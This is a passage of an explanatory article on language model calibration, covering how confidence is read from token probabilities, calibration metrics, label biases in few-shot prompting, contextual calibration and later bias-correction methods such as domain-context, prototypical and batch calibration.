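# Prompt format, label bias and surface-form effects on language model calibration

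## How confidence is read from a prompt, and two meanings of calibration

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and their probabilities add up to one. Researchers often use these probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence. If the text ends with a yes-or-no question and the model gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.8, they take 0.8 as its confidence in that answer.

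In the statistical sense, a model is well calibrated when the answers it assigns 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. People need this match to decide whether to act on a model's answer or check it first. But a model's measured confidence in an answer such as "Yes" partly reflects the prompt, not just the evidence for that answer. It changes with the order of the options, the words used as class labels, the examples earlier in the prompt and the prompt's layout.

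### The parts of a prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, divide a prompt into a format, a set of training examples and the order of those examples. In their illustration, GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The format, or template, is the fixed text and layout, here "Input:" before each review and "Sentiment:" after it. The prompt begins with two worked examples, called demonstrations: "Subpar acting.", labelled Negative, and "Beautiful film.", labelled Positive. The review to be classified, "Amazing.", comes next, and the prompt ends with "Sentiment:". A prompt with demonstrations is "few-shot", and one without them is "zero-shot". "Positive" and "Negative" are the label tokens, and the model's probability for each class is the probability it gives to that class's token as the next one.

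GPT-3 in that experiment was a base model, trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on instructions and suitable replies, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of replies steer the training. Its developers also wrap each message in a chat template, a set of special tokens and role markers. Next-token training rewards probabilities that match how often each token really follows, whereas training on human preferences rewards replies that people like, which does not by itself keep the probabilities in line with frequencies. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined calibration almost entirely in base models and looked only briefly at RLHF versions.

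### Three ways to score one question

Experimenters have more choice in how they read a model's confidence from a multiple-choice question than from a film review. For example, the question "Port of Spain is the capital of which country?" might have the options (A) Barbados, (B) Jamaica, (C) Trinidad and Tobago and (D) Saint Lucia. There are three usual ways to turn the model's output into scores for these options.

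The simplest way to get a model's confidence from a prompt is to list the options with their letters, end the prompt with "Answer:" and read the probability of each letter. Kadavath and colleagues used this type of layout, in which each option corresponds to a single token.

Another way is to score the full answer string. The prompt then usually leaves out the list of options, and the experimenter multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

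$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid\text{prompt},t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one, so long answers tend to score low. To offset this, many experimenters average the logarithms of the *n* token probabilities. A log-probability is 0 when the token is certain and more negative when the token is less likely.

The numbers below are invented, and each word counts as one token. "Trinidad" has a probability of 0.30, and once it appears, "and" (0.95) and then "Tobago" (0.98) are nearly certain.

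| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the full string | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Barbados | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| (B) Jamaica | 0.20 | 0.35 | −1.05 |
| (C) Trinidad and Tobago | 0.55 | 0.28 | −0.43 |
| (D) Saint Lucia | 0.05 | 0.02 | −1.96 |

Letter scoring and per-token averaging both give the right answer, (C) Trinidad and Tobago, while full-string scoring gives Jamaica. To get the confidence in (C) under each method, the experimenter divides its score by the total for the four options, first converting the per-token averages back from logarithms. The result is 0.61 by letter, 0.33 by full string and 0.49 by per-token average.

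Each scoring method distorts the confidence estimate differently. The letter's probability can include a bias toward the letter C that has nothing to do with Port of Spain. The full string's probability excludes other wordings of the same answer, such as "Trinidad & Tobago" or "the Republic of Trinidad and Tobago". The average favors any answer whose later tokens are almost fully predictable from its first, as "and Tobago" is here. A figure for the model's confidence on this question is therefore hard to interpret without the scoring method.

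### Measuring calibration

Once each prediction has a confidence, an experimenter can compare confidence with results. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the usual summary number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts *N* predictions into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with a weight for the size of the bin:

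$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|b_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b_m)-\text{conf}(b_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*b*ₘ| is the number of predictions in bin *m*, acc is the share that are correct, and conf is their mean confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9, and 45 of those answers are right, an accuracy of 0.75. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6, and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The model is overconfident by 0.15 in the first group and underconfident by 0.05 in the second. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the questions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

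The result depends on the bins. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, mean confidence is 0.78, accuracy is 0.71 and the ECE drops to 0.07, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Wang lists this loss of detail as a known bias of the measure. Papers also differ in which predictions they include. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and, for multiple-choice questions, counted only the option with the highest probability. ECEs from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

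Many papers also report the Brier score and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

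AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, while ECE depends on their values. If every 0.9 in the example became 0.75 and every 0.6 became 0.65, the ECE would fall from 0.11 to zero. The AUROC would stay at 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, because the order would be unchanged. The Brier score, which is sensitive to both properties, would improve only from 0.22 to 0.20. The model would then be perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its confidences would still be almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A model can also rank its answers well but give them poorly calibrated confidences.

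### Calibration as zeroing an instrument

Much of the work on prompts uses "calibration" in a different sense. Zhao and colleagues compare GPT-3 to a voltage meter or weighing scale whose readings are off. Users zero such a device before use, and the paper proposes a similar correction for a model that leans towards certain labels. A footnote adds that "this goal is distinct from statistical calibration". The paper's title and headings omit this distinction, so a reader who sees "calibrated" GPT-3 in a chart may think its probabilities are trustworthy.

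With one of their prompts, GPT-3 gave the label "Positive" high probabilities for many reviews, including negative ones, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced frequent false positives. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 would have brought validation accuracy to 94%. The model had ranked the reviews well, but the cut-off was too low. This result doesn't show whether reviews given a probability of 0.9 are positive nine times in ten.

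In an invented example that separates the two aims, a model labels 100 reviews, half of them positive. For 50 reviews it gives "Positive" a probability of 0.99, and 35 of these are positive. For the other 50 it gives a probability of 0.60, and only 15 are positive. Since both probabilities exceed 0.5, the model labels every review "Positive" and is right half the time.

Now suppose the model gives "Positive" 0.90 even when the review is a dummy such as "N/A". A correction similar to that of Zhao and colleagues divides each label's probability by its probability for the dummy, then rescales the pair to add up to one. The 0.99 for "Positive" becomes 0.92. The 0.60 becomes 0.14, which leaves 0.86 for "Negative", so the second group of reviews is now labeled "Negative". Accuracy rises to 70%, with 35 right answers in each group, but average confidence is now 0.89.

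Statistical calibration needs a different correction, commonly temperature scaling, which Wang describes as a single parameter that sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. The experimenter divides the scores used to compute the probabilities by a temperature, normally chosen on questions with known answers. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which label ranks first. In this case a temperature of 2.5 works well.

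| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| After removing the label preference | 70% | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| After a further temperature of 2.5 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The first repair changed the answers but left the model badly overconfident, while the second changed only the confidence. "Bias correction" is a clearer name for methods of the first type, and it reserves "calibration" for its statistical meaning. A bias correction may well lower the ECE, as it does here, but a rise in accuracy is not evidence that the ECE has fallen.

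### Who can read the probabilities

These methods require access to the model's token probabilities. Letter scoring uses the probabilities of several candidate tokens at one position, and string scoring uses the probability of text that the experimenter supplies. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, can compute both. Most commercial models are accessed through an API, the interface through which outside programs send prompts, and the company decides whether it returns log-probabilities ("logprobs" in the documentation).

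Under OpenAI's rules as of 25 November 2026, access to log-probabilities depends on reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much intermediate reasoning a model generates before it answers. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, instructs them to remove the log-probability parameters from any request unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they cannot return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms this for Astra in its entry for 3 September, so outsiders cannot carry out the measurements described above on that model. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer "none", which implies that they can still return log-probabilities. The guide has no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out on 17 November according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

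An API may fail to return usable log-probabilities even when its documentation allows them. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the generated token but produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives, and a later post reported that GPT-5.4 returned twenty while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The older GPT-4.1 nano accepted a request for twenty in a test that a user posted in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. These are users' tests, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since. The fault matters for letter scoring because an experimenter who sees only the probability of the generated token, such as "C", cannot compare it with the probabilities of A, B and D.

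Google lets developers reach its Gemini models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin requested log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through this interface, and the request failed. A reply confirmed that the interface did not yet support them. The thread is undated and does not cover Google's own API.

OpenAI has also sold a partial substitute since October 2026. Its *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) presents a service, built on GPT-6 Luna, for questions with a bounded set of answers. A developer can ask whether a product in a photograph has visible damage and receive a probability between 0 and 1, as Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) explains. The service can also choose from fixed options or give a score on a set scale. An experimenter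 could compute an ECE from the probabilities, or reword the question and measure how the probability changes. However, most bias corrections work on how the model divides its probability among label tokens, which a single probability for the whole question does not reveal.

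## Four sentiment examples: majority, recency and common-token bias in GPT-3

Four worked examples can appear in a prompt in 24 orders. Zhao and colleagues found that the order affected GPT-3's answers a great deal, even though it carries no information about the film review that comes next. They traced much of the effect to three kinds of preference for particular labels and proposed a correction, contextual calibration, which later researchers still use as a baseline.

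The team tested GPT-3 in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model with 1.5 billion. The percentages below describe these older models and are not estimates for current ones.

### The same examples in a different order

SST-2 is a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, evenly split between positive and negative. The researchers drew ten sets of four examples from it and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on every order of each set. Reordering alone could change accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best results of the time. The order sometimes mattered more than which examples the prompt contained.

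The effect also appeared with only two demonstrations. One review, labeled Negative, called a film "fairly lame", and the other, labeled Positive, called a film "worth seeking". Accuracy was 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive review first.

Longer prompts and larger models did not reliably make accuracy stable. It still varied widely with 16 demonstrations and, on some tasks, with the 175-billion-parameter model. The team wrote 14 more templates for the film reviews. Some gave better average accuracy than others, but accuracy with each still depended heavily on the choice of demonstrations.

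A strong bias towards one label can keep accuracy near 50% even when the model's label probabilities separate good reviews from bad ones.

### Three sources of label preference

Majority label bias is the tendency to predict answers that are frequent in the prompt. When one class had more demonstrations than the other, GPT-3 2.7B predicted that class far too often. A prompt with one demonstration is the extreme case because it contains only one label. On DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries on 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating the class of its only demonstration.

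The same bias appeared when GPT-3 had to supply a fact instead of choosing a label. The LAMA test consists of unfinished statements such as "Khalid Karami was born in". With four completed statements in the prompt, 50.2% of the predictions repeated one of the four answers, but only 24.7% of the correct answers matched one. At least a quarter of all predictions were therefore wrong repetitions. Some of these may have occurred because the answers in the prompt were common words that the model would have overused anyway.

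Recency bias is a tendency to favour answers that appear near the end of the prompt. GPT-3 2.7B strongly favoured Negative when the prompt contained two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, even though the classes were balanced. Recency could also outweigh the majority label, since nearly 90% of predictions were Negative when three positive reviews were followed by one negative.

On LAMA, the model repeated the first demonstration's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than that answer was correct. The excess was 8.3 points for the second demonstration, 14.3 for the third and 16.1 for the fourth. These figures come from only three sets of demonstrations, so the differences between neighbouring positions are rough, but the higher values for the last two positions fit the results on film reviews.

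Common-token bias is GPT-3's tendency to produce words that were frequent in its training text, and it comes from training rather than from the demonstrations. On LAMA, GPT-3 often answered with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rarer one. On DBPedia, where every topic is equally frequent, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the labels, word frequency correlated at 0.67 with how often GPT-3 predicted the class. The frequency estimates came from Google's counts of words in books because the words could not be counted in GPT-3's own training data.

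That correlation rests on 14 labels, so it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Later evidence also weakens the frequency explanation. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 20 pairs of label words. In 14 cases, a model heavily favoured one word of a pair and one word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other. The model favoured the more frequent word in only seven of these cases. Models have preferences among label words before they see any demonstration, but frequency in ordinary text is a poor guide to which word they favour.

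### From three biases to one cut-off

The three biases can reinforce or offset one another. Zhao and colleagues found that their joint effect was typically a simple shift in the output probabilities. For a task with two labels, a simplified way to write this is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Positive})}{P(\text{Negative})}=e(x)+s$$

Here *e*(*x*) is the evidence in review *x*, and *s* is the shift that the prompt and the label words produce equally for every review. The left-hand side is the log-odds of Positive, which is zero when the two labels are equally likely. A model with no label preference has *s* = 0 and predicts Positive whenever the evidence is above zero. If *s* is positive, the evidence favours Positive only when the log-odds exceed *s*.

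This explains why GPT-3 needed a cut-off of 0.68 to reach 94% accuracy in the earlier example. That cut-off corresponds to a shift of log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. The researchers did not measure how much each bias contributed to the shift, and the two-term formula would fail if a bias affected some reviews more than others.

### Contextual calibration

Finding the best cut-off normally requires a set of reviews with known labels, but in few-shot work the only labelled reviews may be the handful already in the prompt. Contextual calibration estimates the shift without further labelled data. The experimenter keeps the prompt, including the demonstrations and their order, but replaces the test review with a content-free input such as "N/A". If that input carries no evidence for either label, *e*(*x*) is zero and any remaining preference is the shift. The model's label probabilities for this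 input are the label prior.

With the "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film." demonstrations, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a probability of 0.618 for Positive and therefore 0.382 for Negative. Dividing each label's probability by its value for "N/A" gives both labels a score of 1 on that input. The experimenter then divides the label probabilities for real reviews by the same two numbers.

Take an invented review for which the model gives 0.60 to Positive and 0.40 to Negative:

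$$\frac{0.60}{0.618}\approx0.97\qquad\frac{0.40}{0.382}\approx1.05$$

The uncorrected answer is Positive because its probability, 0.60, is above one half. After the correction, Negative has the higher score, since 0.60 is lower than the probability the model gives Positive when there is no review.

With two labels, the division is equivalent to moving the cut-off from 0.5 to the prior for Positive, here 0.618. This doesn't change how reviews rank by their probability of being positive, so any gain in accuracy comes from a better-placed cut-off. With more labels, each one has its own divisor.

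### One label but several confidences

The correction settles which label to choose, but it does not settle how confident the model is in it. Zhao and colleagues write the procedure as

$$\hat{\mathbf q}=\text{softmax}(\mathbf W\hat{\mathbf p}+\mathbf b)$$

The vector **p̂** holds the label probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. **W** is a diagonal matrix containing one divided by each label's prior, and **b** is zero, so **Wp̂** is the list of quotients computed above. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing the results by their total. It doesn't affect the predictions, because the researchers chose the label with the highest score, and that label is the same before and after softmax.

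To get a confidence, an experimenter could apply the softmax or divide each quotient by the sum of the quotients. The paper also mentions subtracting the prior from each probability instead of dividing by it. With two labels, all three methods choose the same answer. The table applies them to the review above and to a clearer one with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

| Method | Review with 0.60 for Positive | Review with 0.95 for Positive |
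|---|---|---|
| No correction | Positive, 0.60 | Positive, 0.95 |
| Divide by the prior, then renormalise | Negative, 0.52 | Positive, 0.92 |
| Divide by the prior, then softmax | Negative, 0.52 | Positive, 0.80 |
| Subtract the prior, then softmax | Negative, 0.51 | Positive, 0.66 |

For the clearer review, the quotients are about 1.54 and 0.13. Renormalising them gives 1.54/(1.54 + 0.13), or 0.92, while the softmax gives 0.80. If the model were right on 90% of answers like this one, it would look slightly overconfident at 0.92 and clearly underconfident at 0.80.

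Renormalising is better justified because it is the same as subtracting *s* from the log-odds. The softmax version changes confidence even when there is no label preference to remove. With a prior of 0.5 for each label, renormalising leaves a probability of 0.95 unchanged, while the softmax lowers it to 0.86. With the prior of 0.618, the softmax cannot give Positive more than 0.83, however clear the review.

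Part of the reason is that OpenAI's API gave the researchers only probabilities, whereas this type of correction usually works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The choice didn't harm their results, which concern accuracy, but an ECE computed after contextual calibration will depend on which version was used.

### Gains in accuracy and the choice of dummy input

For the main results, the team drew five random sets of demonstrations per task, in arbitrary order and without balancing their labels. The table gives mean accuracy in percent with four demonstrations, before and after contextual calibration.

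| Task | GPT-3 2.7B before | GPT-3 2.7B after | GPT-3 175B before | GPT-3 175B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 59.1 | 79.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 43.3 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| TREC (types of question) | 25.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 | 69.7 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 61.0 | 66.0 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 44.0 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
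| LAMA (facts) | 35.8 | 37.4 | 62.0 | 61.8 |

The gains are large where the uncorrected model did badly, but on film reviews the largest GPT-3 already did well and had little room to improve. The abstract gives the greatest gain as 30.0 percentage points, but the detailed results include larger ones. On DBPedia without demonstrations, for example, the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7%.

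Accuracy also often became more stable. On AGNews with four demonstrations, the standard deviation across example sets fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points for the largest model. But on TREC it rose from 11.5 to 13.2 points for the smallest model. The correction could also lower accuracy. When the prompt had no demonstrations, GPT-2's accuracy on CB, a three-way test of whether one text implies another, fell from 44.6% to 17.9%.

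The method assumes that the dummy input is neutral. The researchers tested this assumption by trying different dummy inputs, and the table shows some of the resulting accuracies, in percent.

| Dummy input | SST-2, one demonstration | AGNews, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
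| "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds" | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
| Average over three dummies | 79.0 | 66.5 |

Every dummy input improved on the uncorrected model, but the results for SST-2 differ by about ten points, so the estimated label prior depends on which meaningless input is used. The last row averages the probabilities for "N/A", the empty string and a placeholder that some other models use for a hidden word. The team adopted this average for all tasks because it did best on AGNews, so the AGNews result slightly overstates the method's performance. On that task, the method also performed nearly as well as the best divisors the researchers could find using labelled validation data. The next section covers other ways to estimate the prior that later researchers have proposed.

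### What attention contributes

Zhao and colleagues could observe only GPT-3's outputs. Researchers using open-weight models have since looked for the cause of the biases inside the network, mainly in attention, the operation by which a language model uses information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head gives every available position in the text a weight, with the weights summing to one, and outputs the weighted average of the information from those positions.

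Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, studied the open-weight models Llama-7B and GPT-J. They replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar", which give no clue to the answer. In each model they found six attention heads that raised the probability of "foo" and six that raised the probability of "bar". Disabling the six heads for the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. They propose that these heads compare the test sentence with each demonstration and copy the label of those that match.

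This process alone would produce majority label bias. Each demonstration of a label attracts some attention, so a label with more demonstrations tends to attract more in total. When the researchers removed one of two "foo" demonstrations, the total attention on "foo" fell and the attention on "bar" rose.

One proposed explanation for recency bias is the positional information that a network uses to represent word order. When the "foo" demonstrations were moved from the end of the prompt to the beginning, the attention on "foo" fell. Removing the positional component from the 12 heads narrowed the gap between early and late demonstrations but did not close it. The remaining gap is attributed to earlier layers, where position also affects what the network extracts from the text.

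Their attempted repairs left most of both biases in place, which shows how much the account leaves unexplained. Strengthening the under-represented label reduced the accuracy change from unbalanced demonstrations by 29.1% in Llama and 14.9% in GPT-J. Removing the positional component reduced the variation in accuracy between demonstration orders by 23.4% in Llama and 10.6% in GPT-J.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, found a more concentrated source of recency bias in Llama-2 7B, an attention head. When the prompt contained one positive and one negative demonstration, this head gave much more weight to whichever came last, regardless of the test review. Another head in the same layer weighted the two positions about equally on average and tended to give more weight to the demonstration whose label matched the review's sentiment. That pattern alone would have classified 35 of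 40 reviews correctly. They traced common-token bias to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Some components there raised the score of "positive" above that of "negative" whatever the input.

The transformer architecture does not inevitably favour the end of the prompt. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) mathematically analyses two opposing influences. The rule that each token can draw only on earlier ones favours the beginning of a text, increasingly so in deeper networks, while common ways of encoding relative position favour nearby tokens. The balance between the two influences can differ between models.

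### The three biases in newer models

Direct evidence from models released in 2025 and 2026 comes mainly from small open-weight models and is clearer for recency bias than for majority or common-token bias. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, both from 2025, and the slightly older Llama-3.2-3B. They found attention heads, which they call brakes, that lower the score of the most recent label. The model leaned towards the last label when about two dozen of these heads were disabled. These models therefore still have a pull towards recent labels, but the brake heads largely cancel it.

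In some newer models, the preference for one label runs against what majority label bias and recency bias predict. Guo and Yuan gave Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, and the older Llama-3-8B eight film reviews, alternating between positive and negative and ending with a negative one. Majority label bias should have no effect here because the labels are balanced, and recency bias should favour "negative". Yet Qwen answered "positive" for 88% of 200 test reviews, and Llama for 91%. The preference for the word "positive" was evidently stronger than any effect of the last example.

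Majority label bias has reappeared in several recent experiments, though often with models from 2024. In *BiasICL* (2025), the rate at which models that read both images and text diagnosed skin cancer and collapsed lungs rose nearly linearly with the share of positive examples in the prompt. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), the model Phi-4 gave the same label to every input on one task when the prompt held a single demonstration, which resembles the drop in GPT-3. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports accuracies of 12% or less in six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters when all demonstrations had the same label.

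The effect may not be symmetric. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. With three "Yes" examples and one "No", it accepted 86.0% of the answers from one benchmark, compared with 56.5% for the human consensus. With one "Yes" and three "No", it accepted 58.0%, close to the human figure. However, the researchers tested only one set of examples for each skew, and the two sets also differed in their mix of question types.

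In a related experiment in *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models, including large commercial ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge a series of items within one conversation. Earlier verdicts of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" shifted later ones by about five percentage points on average, and their position in the conversation made no difference. Temkit distinguishes this from majority label bias because the earlier turns are full exchanges rather than labelled demonstrations. The paper defines a positive score as a shift towards the earlier verdicts but gives the average for such a shift as a negative number, so the direction of the effect needs careful interpretation.

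Contextual calibration has had mixed results on newer models. Guo and Yuan applied it to 45 combinations of model and label words in which the model gave one label at least 80% of the time. It restored a reasonable balance in 16 of them, and it upset 2 of 41 combinations that had been balanced. It repaired 10 of the 19 skewed combinations from the two models that, like GPT-3, write from left to right, but only 6 of the 26 from diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps. In many of the failures, the preference measured with a dummy input was much smaller than the model's preference on real reviews, so dividing by it removed too little.

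## Estimating and removing label bias: later correction methods

Contextual calibration estimates the label prior from a dummy input such as "N/A", so it works only as well as that estimate. Four later methods also remove a label prior, but estimate it from the task's own words, predictions or demonstrations.

### Why "N/A" is a poor stand-in for no evidence

A dummy input can have its own meaning. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) applied the "N/A" correction to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on three sets of reviews. The model's predictions then leaned towards Positive, which suggests that GPT-J associates "N/A" with slightly negative sentiment. A longer string of "N/A"s strengthened this bias, while the same number of random English words did not cause it.

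A dummy input can also give a poor estimate of the bias when a task compares two texts. In the QNLI dataset, for example, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, so "N/A" has to replace both. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) suspect that the model treats the match as evidence that one text supports the other. Contextual calibration lowered the QNLI accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a small version of a 2023 Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

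This mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested contextual calibration on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The method lowered both models' accuracy on QNLI and RTE by 2.9 to 5.8 percentage points, but raised accuracy on MNLI and MRPC, which also compare two texts.

A third weakness is that "N/A" contains none of the task's vocabulary. Fei and colleagues give the example of a model that reads medical notes and labels patients "sick" or "healthy". Ordinary words in such notes occur more often in texts about sick people, so they push the model towards "sick" regardless of the note's content. They call this domain-label bias.

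The effect was large on a collection of tweets with nearly equal numbers of hateful and neutral messages. GPT-J gave the two labels roughly equal probability when the input was random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05 when the random words came from the tweets.

### Random words from the task: domain-context calibration

The remedy that Fei and colleagues propose is to build the dummy input from the task's own words. The experimenter pools the words of the unlabelled test texts and draws as many at random as an average text contains. The result has the vocabulary of the task but no grammatical meaning. The experimenter repeats the draw *M* times and averages the model's label probabilities:

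$$\bar P(y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}P(y\mid r_j,C)$$

Here *r*ⱼ is the *j*-th random text and *C* is the rest of the prompt, including any demonstrations. The corrected answer for a real text *x* is the label with the highest value of

$$\frac{P(y\mid x,C)}{\bar P(y)}$$

With the priors of 0.95 and 0.05, the corrected answer would be "hate" only if GPT-J gave "hate" a probability above 0.95. The researchers used 20 random texts per task, and about 50 unlabelled texts were enough to supply their words.

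They tested GPT-J on 24 classification datasets and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a subset of them, measuring macro-F1. This is the average across classes of the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a class's predictions that are right) and recall (the share of its members that the model finds). With eight demonstrations, the correction raised average macro-F1 by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. The gains were largest where domain-label bias was strongest, as in three sets of tweets labelled for hate, irony and offensive language. The table gives the average macro-F1 on those three sets, in percent.

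| Model and number of demonstrations | No correction | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, eight | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, eight | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002, eight | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

The last row is an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, so the benefit was not limited to base models. In further tests on GPT-J, replacing "N/A" with one random English word helped, and using more words helped further. Drawing the words from the task instead of general English brought another large improvement.

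### Clusters of predictions: prototypical calibration

An experimenter can also use the distribution of the model's predictions on real texts instead of a dummy input. Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, assume that texts of the same class receive similar label probabilities and so form a cluster, even if all the clusters lie on the same side of the usual cut-off.

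The method begins with a set of unlabelled texts. For each text, the experimenter renormalises the label probabilities and takes their logarithms, which gives a vector **x** with one entry per label. A Gaussian mixture model then describes all these vectors as a blend of *N* bell-shaped clusters, one for each class:

$$P(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_n\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{x}\mid\boldsymbol\mu_n,\boldsymbol\Sigma_n)$$

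Cluster *n* has a centre **μ**ₙ, a spread **Σ**ₙ and a weight αₙ, which is its share of the texts. Expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm, finds these values by alternately estimating how likely each text is to belong to each cluster and recomputing the values from those estimates.

The clusters have no names yet. To match them with labels, the experimenter tries to pair each cluster with a label that has a high average log-probability in it, and chooses the pairing with the highest total:

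$$\text{score}(k)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mu_{n,k_n}$$

where *k*ₙ is the label paired with cluster *n*. Since expectation-maximisation can settle on a poor solution, the researchers ran it from 100 random starting points and kept the result with the best score.

Suppose a model's predictions on film reviews form two clusters, centred on probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75 for "Positive". With a cut-off of 0.5, the model would call every review positive. Pairing the first cluster with Positive and the second with Negative gives a score of log 0.95 + log 0.25, or −1.44. The opposite pairing gives −3.28. The first pairing scores higher, so the 0.75 cluster becomes the negative one.

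A new text receives the label of the cluster in which its vector has the highest density, 𝒩(**x** | **μ**ₙ, **Σ**ₙ). Han and colleagues omitted the weight αₙ from this step because class frequencies in the test set may differ from those in the texts used to fit the clusters.

The experiments covered five models, from GPT-2-large with 0.8 billion parameters to Bloom with 176 billion, and nine datasets. Correcting with the clusters raised accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points over no correction and 6 points over contextual calibration. On SST-2, with four demonstrations, GPT-2-XL scored 66.3% without correction, 79.9% with contextual calibration and 90.4% with the clusters. The standard deviation across sets of demonstrations fell from 13.7 to 0.6 points. In some cases accuracy dropped. With eight demonstrations, Bloom's accuracy on DBPedia fell from 88.4% to 85.1%.

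### The average over a batch: Batch Calibration

Zhou and colleagues found the clusters unstable on harder tasks and returned to a single prior per label. They estimate it by averaging the model's predictions over a batch of *M* real, unlabelled test texts:

$$\bar p(y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}P(y\mid x_i,C)$$

The experimenter divides each label's probability by this average and chooses the label with the highest quotient. The method needs no extra model runs because it uses predictions the experimenter has to compute anyway, whereas domain-context calibration needs 20 extra runs for each prompt.

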